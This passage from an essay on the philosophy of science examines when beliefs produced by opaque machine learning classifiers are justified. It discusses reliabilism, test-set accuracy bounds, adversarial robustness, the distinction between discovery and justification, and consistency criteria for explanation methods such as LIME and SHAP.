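Reliabilists deny that anyone has to inspect the reasoning. In the philosopher Alvin Goldman's version, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compares this to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow. We couldn't conclude the same about an unreliable machine that made a good cup by luck.

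Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations. Many simulations have more steps than a person could ever check, so if justified belief required checking them all, nobody could believe the results. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists may believe the results of a reliable simulation, and they describe four sources of evidence that it is reliable:

- **Verification and validation:** checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
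- **Robustness analysis:** checking whether models with different structures give the same result.
- **History:** the successes and failures of earlier simulations.
- **Expert knowledge:** the judgement of people in the field, which they consider a rather weak source on its own.

Unlike Goldman, they also want scientists to have reasons for trusting these sources, and they admit they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the account to algorithms in general. It defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true "most of the time", and requires people to have specified, coded and maintained it using several kinds of outside evidence.

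Some of this evidence is weaker for a classifier than for a simulation. Verification compares a program with a mathematical model that scientists wrote down beforehand. Nobody writes down the rules that a network will learn, so verification can show that the computer multiplies the weights correctly but not that the weights are good.

Robustness analysis is also harder. Durán and Formanek give the example of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one following individual people and the other following populations linked by travel. They call for models that differ substantially in structure, not just in their starting conditions. Retraining the same network from a new random start would therefore not qualify. A different network design might, but only to the extent that the two designs don't share their errors.

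Grote and colleagues object more broadly that a history of use and expert judgement are good evidence that a tool is reliable only in a field with settled standards for using it, and machine learning often disrupts those standards. They suspect that this kind of reliabilism may presuppose what it is meant to provide. They also complain that Duede, who calls for a new account of reliability, says little about what it would look like beyond better tools for interpreting networks.

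### Reliable over which images

Any definition based on the share of true outputs must specify which outputs count. The imaginary lens finder is right 99.9% of the time, which easily meets the standard of "most of the time", but about ten in eleven of its "lens" labels are wrong. An astronomer who believed each of those labels because the program is reliable would usually be wrong.

The definition also has to say which images count. Grote and colleagues explain what a test can guarantee. Suppose that N test images come at random from the same source as the images to be labelled later, and that nobody used them to choose the network. Before anyone draws the sample, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

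chance that the measured accuracy is off by δ or more ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nδ²)

With 1,000 test images, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. This holds even if nobody understands the network, but it applies only to average accuracy, and only while the images come from the same source.

Adversarial examples complicate the choice of images on which to judge a classifier's reliability, because they are extremely close to the test images but almost never appear among them. Random noise of the same size seldom makes an ordinary network misread an image, but a search can nearly always find an error close by. The network is therefore reliable if it has to be right about most of the images in a neighbourhood, but almost never if it has to be right about all of them.

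Reliabilism evaluates a process by how often it is right, which points to the first of these standards. Grote and colleagues report Buijsman's argument that a process need only be reliable in circumstances similar to the actual ones. Circumstances could count as similar if the image's brightness values differ only slightly, or if the image is one the same telescope would record on another night. A classifier can be very fragile in the first sense of similarity and dependable in the second.

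Many philosophers hold that a true belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. They call this condition safety, and Vandenburgh applies it to machine learning. Whether a classifier meets the condition depends on how it is used as well as on the network. An insurer's software can easily go wrong if claimants have a reason to alter their scans, because searching for a harmful change takes little effort. For a galaxy classifier, an adversarial example is a remote possibility unless something such as a new compression method shifts images in a harmful direction. Each of those images could then easily be mislabeled, even though no one had searched for an error.

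It means little to call a classifier "robust" without saying what it is robust to. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness as the relative stability of some target, such as accuracy, under specific changes to something else. For example, Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted small perturbations but did worse than an ordinary network on images with fog.

### Proposing a hypothesis and establishing it

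In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that opacity often doesn't matter, because scientists can use a network to find an idea and then support it another way. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which scientists evaluate the reasons for believing it. A hypothesis from a dream can still be a good one if later evidence supports it.

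His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians can describe a knot by geometric measurements or by algebraic ones, and some suspected a connection between the two. Researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity called the signature from the geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so a connection seemed likely. The researchers found that three measurements mattered most and used them to guess a formula. After discovering counterexamples, they revised the formula and proved the new version with a proof that does not depend on the network.

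In the other example, a network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with an area under the curve of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. When the researchers compared its predictions with maps of known physical quantities, they found that three quantities geophysicists had not thought relevant explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. Here the network's role is harder to separate from the evidence, because geophysics has no proofs. The three quantities would have to predict aftershocks that the researchers had not used to find them.

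Euclid's data release uses classifiers in both ways. In the search for gravitational lenses, networks select candidates and experts inspect them, so nobody has to accept an object as a lens because of its score. In the catalogue of galaxy shapes, other researchers use the network's labels directly as data. Duede would put these labels in the context of justification, where the lack of an explanation is a problem. The galaxies with no comparable human labels are the most worrying case.

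Even in the context of discovery, a network's errors can affect a conclusion. Inspecting the network's candidates removes false gravitational lenses but does not recover unusual ones that the network rejected.

### The link to the phenomenon

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning about a phenomenon from a network is a lack of evidence connecting the two, rather than the network's opacity. A network that recognises skin cancer in photographs can contribute to medical understanding because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. By this standard, the network that predicted from knee X-rays whether people ate refried beans explains nothing about diet, and a complete account of its weights would not by itself change that.

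Her view explains why researchers react so differently to two equally opaque networks. But the evidence linking a network to its subject has to cover the pattern the network actually uses. Doctors have excellent evidence that pneumonia changes how the lungs look in an X-ray, yet the network in the pneumonia audit was partly recognising the hospital. That evidence supported diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays in general, but not relying on that particular network. Researchers had to experiment on the network to find this out, but they didn't need a full explanation of it.

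### When to trust an explanation

If relying on a network requires some knowledge of what it responds to, the methods that provide this knowledge have to be trustworthy too. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) point out that researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare with the one a method gives, and propose testing explanations for consistency instead.

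One criterion applies to each method separately. Let z stand for an image together with the label that the network gave it, and X(z) for the method's explanation of that label. For any two cases, the method should satisfy

if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

where d′ measures the difference between two cases and d the difference between two explanations. Here ε is a limit on the difference between cases, which includes their labels, and not only on the size of a perturbation. In words, similar cases should get similar explanations and different cases should get different ones. Researchers have to choose the limits to suit the problem, and Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to the second rule because different cases sometimes do have the same explanation.

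The panda and the "gibbon" show why both rules are necessary. The two pictures look the same, but the network labels them differently, so they are different cases. A method that highlighted the animal's face in both would seem stable, but it would hide that something else had changed the network's answer.

The other criterion is that methods with the same purpose should agree when they explain the same case, and not when they explain different cases. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. LIME fits a simple model around a single input, while SHAP divides the credit for the output among the parts. Schuster and Boge cite a study in which the two rarely agreed.

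Several common methods also fail the test for a single method. Adding the same constant to every input can change some heat maps even when the network's prediction stays the same, which breaks the first rule. Other heat maps look almost identical for two completely different predictions, which breaks the second. In one comparison of many methods, none fully satisfied the first rule, although those that use the network's gradient came closer than those that use only its outputs.

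Schuster and Boge argue that their criteria are necessary for trust but do not claim they are sufficient. Their conceptual study includes no new experiments and leaves open how often an explanation that meets both criteria is correct. Agreement between explanation methods can mislead for the same reason as agreement between networks, since methods that use the same gradient may share its faults. Methods that agree could also identify the right part of an image without showing which property of it mattered, as with the optic disc in the glaucoma test.
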